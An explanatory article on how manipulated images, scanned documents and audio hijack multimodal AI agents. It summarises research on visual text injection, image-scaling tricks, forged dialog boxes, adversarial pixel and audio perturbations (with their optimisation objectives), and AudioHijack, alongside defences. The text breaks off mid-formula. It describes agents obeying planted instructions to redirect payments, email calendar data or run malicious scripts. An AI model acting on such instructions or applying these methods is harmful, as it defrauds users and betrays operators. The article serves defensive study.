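# Multimodal AI agents in autonomous workflows: how manipulated images, documents and sound lead to unintended actions

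## How does an agent turn what it sees or hears into an action?

A multimodal AI agent is software built around a multimodal model, which takes images or sound as input as well as text. The model itself only produces text. The surrounding program connects it to tools, such as an email account or a payment system, and runs it repeatedly until a job is finished, carrying out some of what the model writes as actions. Businesses use such agents to process scanned paperwork, answer customers by chat or telephone, and operate desktop programs from screenshots. Someone who can alter a picture, document or recording that the agent takes in may be able to change what the agent does. An agent can also do harm by misreading a page that nobody has tampered with.

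### One cycle of the loop

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an agent by its loop: a program prompts a model, processes the output (by calling a function that the model has selected, for instance) and puts the result into the next prompt. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, an experimental study of agents that operate computers, write one pass through this loop as three functions. Stripped of the study's notation for images and time steps, they are:

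y = M(observation, task, history)

a = P(y)

E′ = T(E, a)

M is the multimodal model. The observation is the latest input, such as a screenshot, a scanned page, a stretch of speech or the result of the last action. The task is what the user or operator asked for, and the history is the record of earlier cycles. M uses these to produce a text output, y, which often contains a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields (for example, "schedule payment", with an amount, an account and a date).

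P is the action parser, the code that turns y into an executable action a. For a computer-use agent, which works from screenshots, a may be a click at a pair of coordinates or a typed command. If y does not have the right form, P produces no action. E is the state of the environment before the action, meaning the files, records, inboxes and accounts that the tools can reach. T is the environment's response to the action, and E′ is the resulting state. The next observation comes from E′, and the cycle repeats.

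In this basic form, P checks whether an action is well formed, but no function checks whether anyone wanted it. Real products add checks for this, with mixed success.

A plain chatbot stops once it has produced its output, y. If it misreads a figure, a person gets a wrong answer, which does harm only if that person believes it and acts on it. In an agent, the output goes to a parser instead of a person. Liu and colleagues observe that model errors in agents "no longer stop at the response layer" but can continue through parsing and execution. Some errors go no further because the parser rejects a garbled output or a click lands in the wrong window. An error that does get through can result in a deleted file, a sent message or a payment.

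### An invoice, paid twice over

A hypothetical agent in the accounts department of a mid-sized company has the standing task of paying valid invoices on time. It reads invoices that arrive by email, many of them scans. It has four tools, which let it look up a supplier, change a supplier's bank details, schedule a payment and send email.

A paper merchant emails a scanned invoice for 4,800 euros. In the first cycle, the observation is the email with its scanned page, and the model outputs a tool call requesting the merchant's record. The parser recognises the call and the database returns the record, but nothing outside the agent has changed. In the second cycle, the observation also includes the record. The account on file matches the one on the invoice, so the model outputs a call to schedule a payment of 4,800 euros to that account on the due date. The parser accepts the call, and E′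 now differs from E because the accounts system holds an order to pay. In the third cycle, the agent sends the merchant a short confirmation. In the fourth, the model writes that the invoice is done and makes no tool call, so the loop ends.

Now suppose that the scanned page carries one more line, an instruction to replace the merchant's bank details with a new account before paying. The merchant did not write it. Somebody with access to the merchant's mailbox, or a good imitation of its letterhead, did. If the model follows the line, the run goes like this:

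| Cycle | Model output (y) | Parsed action (a) | Environment afterwards (E′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call to look up the merchant | Database query | No change |
| 2 | Call to change the merchant's bank details | Valid update of a supplier record | The record holds the attacker's account |
| 3 | Call to schedule 4,800 euros to the account on file | Valid payment order | The money is due to go to the attacker |
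| 4 | Call to send a confirmation | Valid email | The merchant expects its money |

The misreading happens inside M in cycle 2, when the model treats a sentence on the page as an instruction from the company. Its output is still only text at that point, and if the parser had refused the call, the only result would have been an odd line in a log. **The misreading leads to a transfer of money once the environment executes the bank-details call at the end of cycle 2.** The payment order follows a cycle later and requires no further mistake, because the agent pays the right amount, for a genuine invoice, to the account on file. Next month's invoice may be clean, and the money will still go to the wrong account. The company will probably have to pay the merchant a second time.

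To an observer, the second run looks like a success because the agent finished its task. Liu and colleagues recorded the same pattern in a test environment. An agent whose job involved installing a program viewed a manipulated webpage, opened a terminal, ran the attacker's command, copied a file to the attacker's folder and then went back to the installation. The attacker controlled only one visible region of the webpage, not the user's request, the model, the parser or the execution environment.

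The invoice agent is a risky design by at least one published standard. Meta's October 2025 security guidance advises against running an agent without supervision if it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change state or communicate with the outside (quoted and discussed in Willison's series *Prompt injection*, 2025). The invoice agent meets all three conditions because it reads mail from anyone, opens supplier records and moves money. It may not need the tool for changing bank details.

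### Instructions and data in one input

An agent can follow instructions in an invoice even though nobody told it to, because its model receives everything as a single input. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes how applications join their several inputs into one stream of text, in which the model cannot tell which part came from which source. A multimodal model converts images and sound into internal representations and processes them along with the words of the task, so a scanned page isn't kept separate either.

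Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, and that operation does not distinguish instructions from data. His example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model treats that line as an instruction from the employer.

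Developers label which parts of the input come from the user and which come from a tool, and model makers train their models to give different weight to input depending on its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides direct evidence of why the labels fall short. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activity of language models, which label a piece of text stood under. They used identical text under every label, so the classifiers could learn nothing from the content. When the researchers then tested text whose style and label disagreed, the classifiers followed the style. In one test, a passage written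 like the model's own reasoning but labelled as the user's words registered as 85 percent reasoning and 2 percent user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

Agents do not obey every command planted on a page. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary planted commands succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of trials against every model but one, which obeyed them in 26 percent. An attack designed to exploit the confusion raised the rates to between 56 and 70 percent. The researchers suspect that models resist the ordinary commands because they have memorised what familiar attacks look like, which would explain why they resist less when the attack changes. The experiments used text, so they do not show how far the result applies to words in an image or a recording.

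For the invoice agent, whether a request is legitimate depends almost entirely on who makes it. A request to update the merchant's account is routine if it comes from the head of purchasing and fraud if it comes from a stranger, even when the wording is identical. David C goes beyond the measurements and thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully fix the problem the way they fixed SQL injection. His argument is based on how current models work, though, and the survey lists several lines of research that aim at a real separation, such as blocks of input that a model can read for information but that cannot change its goals or permissions. None of the sources claims that such a separation exists yet.

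### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and confused deputies

*Prompt injection* means getting a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In **direct prompt injection**, the attacker is the user. NIST describes it as the user supplying instructions that the application appends to more trusted ones, such as those of the application's designer. For example, an employee might type to the invoice agent that the spending limit no longer applies. In **indirect prompt injection**, a third party places the instructions in content that the agent processes, without needing to interact with the agent. NIST notes that the victim is often the user. The altered invoice is an example, and because its instruction arrives in an image, it is also a *visual prompt injection*. The same attack in a sound recording is an *auditory prompt injection*.

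A **jailbreak** instead tries to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce, as when someone talks a chatbot into giving advice that its maker trained it to refuse. The invoice agent case was not a jailbreak, because the operator had built the agent to change bank details and none of the model's safety rules prevented it from doing so.

People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely, and experts have disagreed over them. Willison (2024), the developer who named prompt injection, argues that the two are different. In his definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note on an earlier edition of the NIST report, Willison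 also complained that NIST had misclassified jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition treats jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as kinds of "direct prompting attack". One attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, since a third party may plant a jailbreak in a document.

A **confused deputy** is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file the user named, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system allowed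 the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

Every part of the compiler did what its programmers intended. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, with no way to keep them apart. The invoice agent is in the same position, because it holds the company's authority over supplier records while processing text from people who have none. Hardy's remedy was to give the program a single key for each file that both identifies the file and grants access to it, so that the program always acts under a definite authority. David C accepts the comparison but calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says no such remedy will fix it. He wants designers to assume the model can be confused and to limit the resulting damage. He says this damage could include anything an attacker could do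 with direct access to the agent's tools, which here include the payment system.

### Three ways to the wrong action

A third party can plant an instruction in what the agent sees or hears, as on the altered invoice, even when the user is honest and the task is legitimate.

A user can also misuse the agent, in which case the harm comes from the task itself. For example, an employee submits an invoice from a company he secretly owns and asks the agent to pay it. The agent may comply without any injection, or the employee may need a direct injection or a jailbreak to make it pay.

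An agent can also misperceive its input without being attacked. It may read 4,800 as 48,000 on a poor scan, or click the button next to the correct one. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends Hardy's term "confused deputy" to an agent that uses its authority on the wrong screen element, whether because of an attacker or an ordinary mistake.

All three can produce the same log entry, a valid call with plausible fields, but they need different remedies. Screening incoming documents for planted instructions does nothing about a dishonest employee or a misplaced zero, whereas a limit on what the payment tool can send without approval applies whatever the cause.

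## How can an image give an agent instructions?

The extra line on the altered invoice was in plain type, and anyone who opened the scan could have read it. An attacker can also use words that people overlook, a drawing of a dialog box, or a pattern of small pixel changes that contains no words. All four methods are meant to change the model's output, y. Some only require the attacker to show the agent a picture, while others require knowledge of the software that resizes the picture or a copy of the model.

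### Words that anyone can read

A multimodal model can read printed words in a photo or scan, so the simplest attack is to write instructions on the image. The attacker needs to control all or part of one image and have some idea of which tools the agent has, because a tool call with a misspelt name or a wrong field will probably fail. The attacker does not need the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds.

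The model may still ignore the line. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 questions about scanned documents. For each question, they gave the model a tool it didn't need and told it to use the tool only if the user's request explicitly required it. They then added a line of text to the image, meant to trigger a particular tool call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model issued that call with the exact arguments intended, so the success rates measure calls issued, not actions completed.

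When the line used ordinary language to describe what the attacker wanted, Claude Opus 4.7 never made the call, GPT-5.5 made it in 9 percent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 18 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that models treat words in a picture as part of the document rather than a request, perhaps because they get less training in following instructions that arrive as images. If so, models are somewhat better protected against instructions in images than against those in ordinary text.

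It gave little protection. The researchers rewrote the line to include the words they wanted the model's reply to start with, which were the text of the tool call. The model could then both make the call and answer the user's question. A second model kept rewording the line based on the target's replies, for up to 1,600 tries per image. The success rate rose to 47 percent on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and to 85 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

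That is a generous allowance, and in these tests the attacker also knew the user's question. A fraudster who emails an invoice may get one try, although he can practise first on the same commercial model through his own account. Chen and colleagues approximated this by moving finished lines to different documents with different questions. The lines still worked in 30 percent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56 percent on Gemini. Lines tuned only on Claude worked in 20 percent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39 percent on Gemini. In all these tests the image arrived in the user's part of the input. The researchers expect less success when the image arrives as the result of a tool call, as it might for an agent that fetches its own mail, but they did not test that.

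Chen and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, an assistant program that people run on their own devices and connect to chat services such as Discord. They first simulated an OpenClaw agent in a Discord channel where a stranger posts a message and a picture. The stranger tried to overwrite one of the files that OpenClaw loads into its standing instructions at every launch, so that the change would outlast the conversation. Text alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32 percent of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With an image added, the rates were 90 and 100 percent. The researchers then sent one message and one of the images to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini, and got it to download and run a malicious script.

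### Words that people miss

Attackers try to hide the text they put in an image, because obvious text would alert anyone who looks at it. The crudest way is to lower the contrast. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which lets users take a screenshot of a webpage and ask questions about it. Brave, which makes a competing browser, put faint light-blue text on a yellow background, and Comet processed the text as commands. To carry out this attack, an attacker only has to place the text on a page that somebody might screenshot.

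On some models, attacks work less often when the planted text is harder to see. Chen and colleagues varied the text's size and contrast. With letters 8 pixels high, the success rate fell from 47 percent to 7 percent on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5 percent on GPT-5.5. When the band behind the text nearly matched the colour of the page, it fell to zero on both. Neither change made much difference on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still issued the attacker's call in 76 or 77 percent of cases. Text too faint for a company's staff to notice may therefore still affect its model.

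Other attacks exploit a step the user never sees. Many systems shrink large images before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions once shrunk. In bicubic interpolation, a common shrinking method, the software calculates each new pixel from sixteen old ones and gives some more weight than others. An attacker who knows the weights can take a dark part of the picture and brighten mainly the pixels that count most. The area still looks dark at full size, but in the small version the background changes colour and black letters stand out against it.

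So the attacker must know how the system resizes images, and the same resizing method works slightly differently between software libraries. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked out how systems resized images by submitting test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and studying the distortions. Its attack worked on several Google products (the Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, and Google Assistant on an Android phone) and on the AI service Genspark.

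In the attack on the command-line tool, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture, and the agent emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The tool offered no preview of the shrunken image. The researchers had also connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications, using a default configuration that approved every tool call automatically, so the agent could send the email without the user's confirmation.

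Trail of Bits published demonstrations without success rates. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) reported 84.5 percent success on Gemini 2.5 Flash with images they repeatedly adjusted in response to the model's replies, compared with 32.1 percent for fixed images. A single success rate may not show how often a model reads hidden words without acting on them.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether models read text hidden in an image and whether agents act on it. They used an image generator to weave text into textured scenes, such as foliage and woven cloth, and asked four closed models to describe 300 of these pictures and any words in them. An attack counted as successful if the model missed the text at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it after the researchers shrank the picture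 to 64 by 64. The average success rate was 58.75 percent, compared with 17.68 percent when they shrank the pictures to 128 pixels and 5.60 percent at 336. When the researchers placed the pictures on webpages, the pictures changed what an agent did in only about 4 percent of cases.

This kind of picture succeeds less often at moderate sizes, which is reassuring because 64 pixels is a stress test, not a typical setting. There is less reason to expect the same drop with Trail of Bits' method, which tailors each picture to a particular system's resizer.

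### A forged piece of the interface

A drawing of a dialog box can look exactly like a real one to a computer-use agent. The operating system keeps track of which program opened which window, but a screenshot contains only pixels. An attacker who controls an advertisement, a post or part of a webpage can draw a warning there and attach a link to its button. The attacker does not need to know the model's weights or anything about how images are resized, but has to guess what the agent will treat as an obstacle to its task and needs a destination for the link.

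Suppose the invoice agent worked from screenshots, and an email displayed a fake notice that the session had expired, with a button to continue. The model could mistake clicking the button for a step towards paying the invoice. The notice contains no instruction to abandon the user's request, so it may avoid the resistance that Chen and colleagues met when they wrote plain instructions on documents.

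In return, the attacker gets less control. Earlier pop-up attacks steered agents towards one element on the screen. Chen and colleagues regard this as serious, but narrower than making an agent carry out any task the attacker chooses. One click can still start a download or open a page that contains further instructions. A person watching the screen would have a fair chance of spotting the forgery, but many people use an agent so that they don't have to watch.

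### A pattern with no words

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small changes to an image, computed to make a model produce a chosen output. The changes contain no text for a person to read or a text filter to find. The technique was first used against image classifiers and later against models with tools. Bailey and colleagues (2023) crafted images that made such a model issue a malicious tool call, for example one that emails private data to the attacker. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to computer-use agents. The attacker in that paper controls a patch of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post, but cannot send an image directly to the model, so he has to wait for the agent to take a screenshot of the patch.

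The attacker's problem can be written as follows, in a simplified form of the study's notation:

minimise over δ: the average, over many pairs (s, p), of L( M(s + δ, p), y* )

subject to: |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and δᵢ = 0 outside the patch

Here s is a screenshot, and p is all the text the model receives with it, including the user's request. The change to the image is δ, and y* is the target string, the exact output the attacker wants. The loss L is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of y*, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to produce y*. The limit ε keeps each change small. Aichberger and colleagues allowed changes of at most 25 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, and on a desktop background they weakened the changes towards the edges of the patch.

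To find δ, a program calculates the loss for the current image and then works backwards through the model's layers to get the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel value would affect the loss. The program changes every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats the process. The desktop patch had three million pixel values, far too many to adjust by trial and error. The backward calculation uses the model's weights, so the attacker needs a copy of them. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but the provider of a closed model returns only its output, so an attacker has to compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

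Aichberger and colleagues tested their patches in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents that operate a Windows computer. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 Vision models, whose weights Meta has published. The patch filled about a seventh of the screenshot and appeared either on the desktop background or in a social media post. An attack succeeded if the model's output exactly matched a target string, which the agent's software would then execute. One target string was a short program that overloads the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website.

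The table gives the range of results across the targets and settings tested. Temperature controls how random the model's output is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely next token. The screen parser is software that numbers the clickable elements in a screenshot before the model sees it.

| How the patch was computed | What was new in the test | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
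|---|---|---|---|
| On one task and one screenshot | Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| On one task and one screenshot | Tasks | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| On one task and one screenshot | Screenshots | 0% | 0% |
| On 12 tasks and 12 screenshots | Tasks and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| On 12 tasks and 12 screenshots | Tasks, screenshots and screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| On three models, with 12 tasks and 12 screenshots | Model | 0% | 0% |

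A patch computed on one screenshot failed on any other, even if only the desktop icons had moved. The objective therefore averages the loss over a dozen screenshots, which fixed the problem completely at temperature 0. When an agent first had to open a browser and find the social media site, patches on unfamiliar screens still worked in 42 to 67 percent of trials at temperature 0.

The bottom row matters most for anyone who uses a closed model. The researchers computed that patch on the small Llama model, both with and without training to follow instructions, and on the large model with that training. The patch never worked on the large model without the training, even though that model is closely related to the other three. Aichberger and colleagues treat transfer to unseen models as an open challenge. They add that if agents gain hundreds of millions of users, one success in a million would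 still compromise hundreds of systems. The arithmetic is correct, but an experiment with no successes gives no reason to expect even that rate on a model the attacker has not prepared for.

The other assumptions also favour the attacker. The patch has to appear on screen with nothing covering it, and in the social media tests it was always the first post in the feed. The patch for three models took about 74,000 rounds of optimisation on a machine with eight high-end processors. That is a substantial amount of computation but not a prohibitive one, and the attacker can post the resulting picture any number of times without repeating it.

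### Changing the image and the text together

An image perturbation might not need to carry the whole instruction. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) presents CrossInject, an attack that changes three inputs at once. The attacker puts a plain instruction in a document or webpage that the agent consults, and adds a string computed on an open language model to the user's typed command. The third input is a harmless picture. An image generator draws a scene that depicts the attacker's instruction, and the attack perturbs the picture so that several public vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for a model, represent it much like the drawing. The perturbed picture nudges the model toward the attacker's instruction but does not supply a complete target string.

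The researchers tested two agents, one that writes recipes and one that writes poems, on the open models Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. The injected tasks were harmless, such as classifying a sentence as positive or negative, and a language model judged whether the agent had done them. When the instruction was in a local document, CrossInject got the agents to classify the sentence in 84 to 97 percent of trials, compared with 25.3 to 76.3 percent for the plain instruction alone. The gain was much smaller when the injected task was editing text. CrossInject then succeeded in 25.3 to 66 percent of trials, and the plain instruction in 19 to 57.3 percent.

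The perturbed image contributed to CrossInject's success but was not the main cause. An earlier attack that used only a perturbed image had a 0 percent success rate in every test. When Wang and colleagues left the perturbation out of CrossInject, the sentence task still succeeded in 67.3 to 78 percent of trials, so the perturbation added between 6 and 28 percentage points. They also tried the attack on a small self-driving vehicle with standing instructions to obey traffic rules. A typed command to drive past a stop sign worked in 4 of 10 runs on its own and in 9 of 10 with CrossInject.

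CrossInject does not need the weights of the model it targets, but it does need to alter what the user types. The paper merchant's impostor cannot do this, because he controls the invoice and not the accounts department's instructions. CrossInject is therefore better evidence that a slightly altered image can sway a model already close to following an attacker's instructions than that a stranger's image can take over an agent.

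### Which route works on closed models?

Researchers disagree about how practical perturbations are. Aichberger and colleagues consider them a serious threat because people can't see them, text filters can't read them, and one picture can hold a complete program. Several earlier studies also reported success with images against closed models. Chen and colleagues reran two of these perturbation methods on newer models and built a stronger one of their own, which placed no limit on the size of the pixel changes. The results for the same 100 target tool calls were:

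| Content of the image | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed perturbation (best of three methods) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Readable text describing the attacker's task | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Readable text supplying the desired output, first try | 4% | 6% | 32% |
| The same, after up to 1,600 tries | 47% | 47% | 85% |

**On these closed models, readable text works and perturbations fail.** Chen and colleagues suggest a reason. To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to push an image across the boundary between two labels. A tool call is a string of L tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of N, so the attacker needs exactly one of N to the power L possible outputs. Small differences between two models can change a single token and make the call fail. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits the zero that Aichberger and colleagues recorded within one family of models.

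The bottom row somewhat overstates the advantage of readable text, because only that attack could adapt to the target's replies. On the first try, before any feedback, it beat the perturbations by just 4 points on Claude and 6 on GPT-5.5. Repeated attempts accounted for most of its lead on the two most resistant models. Perturbations that could similarly adapt to a closed model's replies might do better, but nobody in these studies demonstrated any.

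Readable text is easier to notice than a computed patch, which helps if a clerk looks at every invoice but matters little if the agent handles the mail overnight. A person may well miss text that appears only when the image is resized, and like readable text, it can be made without the model's weights. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Google's products in 2025 but did not report success rates. Patches become more practical if a company runs its agent on an open model, because anyone can download the weights and compute a patch for exactly that model. An attacker would still have to find out which model the company uses.

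## How can sound give an agent instructions?

If the invoice agent also handles voice messages, a clerk might ask it to summarise a supplier's recording about a late payment and take any steps the recording requires. The clerk's request is honest, but the recording, like the scanned invoice, comes from outside the company. With live sound, an attacker may be able to reach the agent without sending it anything, because a microphone picks up everyone within range and whatever is playing on a nearby speaker.

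### Transcripts and direct listening

Some voice agents are pipelines in which a speech recogniser turns the sound into text and the language model receives only the text. Others use a large audio-language model, which takes in the sound directly.

A transcript keeps the words of a recording but loses most other information. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue systems, states that emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot influence the language model in a pipeline that transcribes speech first. Background noises are usually lost too, and the transcript may not show that two people were talking.

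A spoken instruction passes through a pipeline intact because the transcript preserves the words. A small change to the sound has an effect only if it changes the transcript. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in agents that process sound, describes early attacks that did this by making speech recognisers produce a transcript the attacker had chosen. Still, a filter or a person can check the transcript that a pipeline produces.

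Audio-language models differ in how they pass sound to the language model. In the **discrete-token** design, an encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, e. The software then looks for the closest match in a fixed codebook:

z = the k for which the distance between e and cₖ is smallest

Here cₖ is entry number k in the codebook. The result, z, becomes a token, and the model processes sound tokens and word tokens in one sequence. A token can preserve information that a transcript leaves out, such as a trace of the speaker's tone, but the matching step rounds off small differences. The amount of rounding depends partly on the size of the codebook. SpeechGPT, an early model of this kind, has 1,000 sound tokens, while GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300 each.

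The **continuous-feature** design does not round the encoder's numbers, so it keeps accent, emotion and background sounds in finer detail. An adapter converts the numbers into the same kind of vectors that the model uses for words. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) points out that this design also gives audio more ways to affect how the model interprets the input. A **hybrid** design, such as Kimi-Audio's, combines the tokens with the continuous features.

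Models seem to make little use of the extra information. In *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, a simple pipeline performed about as well as two audio-language models. Among the questions that depended on how the speaker said something, the pipeline did significantly worse only on those about stress and tone. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the models it examined retained acoustic information but largely failed to use it. This does little to protect them, because an attacker with a copy of the model can search for any feature of the sound that changes its output, including features that play no role in normal conversation.

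### A recording with a hidden command

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a search in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. (They are not the team that tested readable text on scanned documents.) Their attack, AudioHijack, alters a recording so that a model processing it does what the attacker wants. The attacker controls only the audio data and neither sees nor changes the user's request, which may be typed or spoken. The recording might be a clip that the user uploads, a participant's speech in an online meeting, or a file that an agent fetches on its own. The attacker does need the weights of the target model or a closely related one.

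Like the image patches, AudioHijack uses an adversarial perturbation. The attacker chooses the model's output, which may be the misbehaviour itself, such as a claim that the recording is empty or a message with a phishing link. To make the model misuse a tool, the attacker chooses either the tool call or the opening of a reply in which the model agrees to the task. After writing that opening, the model tends to continue as though the user had asked for the task.

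In simplified form, the attack looks for an altered recording x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

average over many requests c of L( M(x′, c), r ) + α · D(x′, x_echo) + β · max(κ − W, 0)

As in the image attack, M is the model and L is the loss. The chosen output is r, and the weights α and β set how much the other two terms count.

The attacker averages over many requests because they do not know what the user will ask. Chen, Wang and colleagues computed each recording over 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others. On one model, Voxtral-Mini, recordings computed for a single request induced the behaviour the attacker intended in 18 to 65 percent of trials with new requests. Recordings computed over many requests did so in more than 77 percent.

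The last term shifts the model's attention toward the recording. When a model writes its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much influence that token has. In failed attacks, most of the weight went to the user's request instead of the recording. W is the average weight on the recording, and the term adds a penalty whenever W falls below a floor, κ. On Voxtral-Mini, the term raised the attack's success rate by 1 to 14 percentage points for recordings computed over many requests.

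The middle term concerns what people hear. Adding a perturbation directly to a recording tends to sound like electronic noise. AudioHijack instead cuts the recording into slices of about a fifth of a second and applies a slightly different echo to each, starting from the echo of a real room. D measures how far the result departs from x_echo, the original recording with ordinary room echo. If the attack works as intended, a listener hears someone speaking in a room with a slight echo.

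In discrete-token models, a tiny change to a sound usually leaves its closest codebook entry the same, so the gradient that guides the image attacks does not indicate how to adjust the sound. The researchers obtained a usable gradient by replacing the single closest entry with a weighted blend of entries, which changes smoothly with the sound.

### How well AudioHijack worked

The researchers tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Nine used continuous features, three used discrete tokens and one was a hybrid. Five of the six kinds of misbehaviour involved no tools: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link and adopting a strange persona. Three language models judged the trials. Average success across 13,000 trials ranged from 84 to 94 percent, depending on the misbehaviour.

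The sixth kind was tool misuse, which the researchers tested on the three models that could call tools. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called the right tool with the right details and the call ran. Success averaged 96 percent for one version of an unwanted web search and 79 percent for a two-step task, listing the user's calendar and emailing it to the attacker. These are the ends of the range that the paper gives as its main result. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, so the two-step attack succeeded 59 percent of the time on that model, which lowered the average.

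The exception was SpeechGPT, where the attacks without tools succeeded in only 15 to 42 percent of trials. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to its small codebook, which leaves the attacker few sounds to choose from. One model is weak evidence that coarse tokens protect an agent, and the other two discrete-token models showed no such protection.

The attack works less often in longer recordings. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, the smallest model responded that it heard nothing in 97 percent of trials. In a ten-minute clip the rate fell to 58 percent, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89 percent. Each altered recording took between half an hour and two hours to compute on a machine with two graphics processors.

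The researchers then sent recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. These were the success rates:

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
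| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are for attacks that had already succeeded on a local model, so an untested recording would succeed less often. The first two columns also show transfer between near-copies, because the researchers computed the recordings on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. Only the results for Voxtral Small show transfer to a different language model, and it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini. Its 41 percent success rate for tool misuse is still far higher than that of the image patches, which never worked on a related model that the attacker had not prepared for. The shared encoder may explain the difference. Chen, Wang and colleagues say that transfer between model families remains insufficient.

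**A company that uses a hosted version of an open model should therefore assume that an attacker can prepare an attack on it.** On present evidence, this attack is less of a threat if the company's provider has never released a related open model.

The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title needs a caveat, because the study had no human listeners. It measured the signal instead, and found that the difference between the altered recording and its reference had less than 1/700 of the recording's power. But the reference already had echo added, so this figure does not show whether a person would notice the echo itself. Someone who knew the original recording might notice it, but the clerk with a stranger's voice message has no original to compare it with.

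Several defences worked poorly. Warning the model about injected audio, with examples, lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own reply against the user's request caught 28 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 percent of normal replies. A common way to expose perturbations is to distort the recording and see whether the model's output changes, but this did little better than guessing.

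A check on the model's attention did much better, catching 93 percent of attacks, and 98 percent of its alarms were correct. When the researchers weakened the attention steering to evade the check, detection fell to 69 percent, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. The check also needs access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a closed model would depend on the provider to run it.

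### Commands spoken over the user

Attackers were sending hidden commands to voice assistants long before those assistants contained language models. *DolphinAttack* (2017) used ultrasound, which people cannot hear. A microphone's output is not perfectly proportional to the sound that reaches it:

output = k₁ · S + k₂ · S² + …

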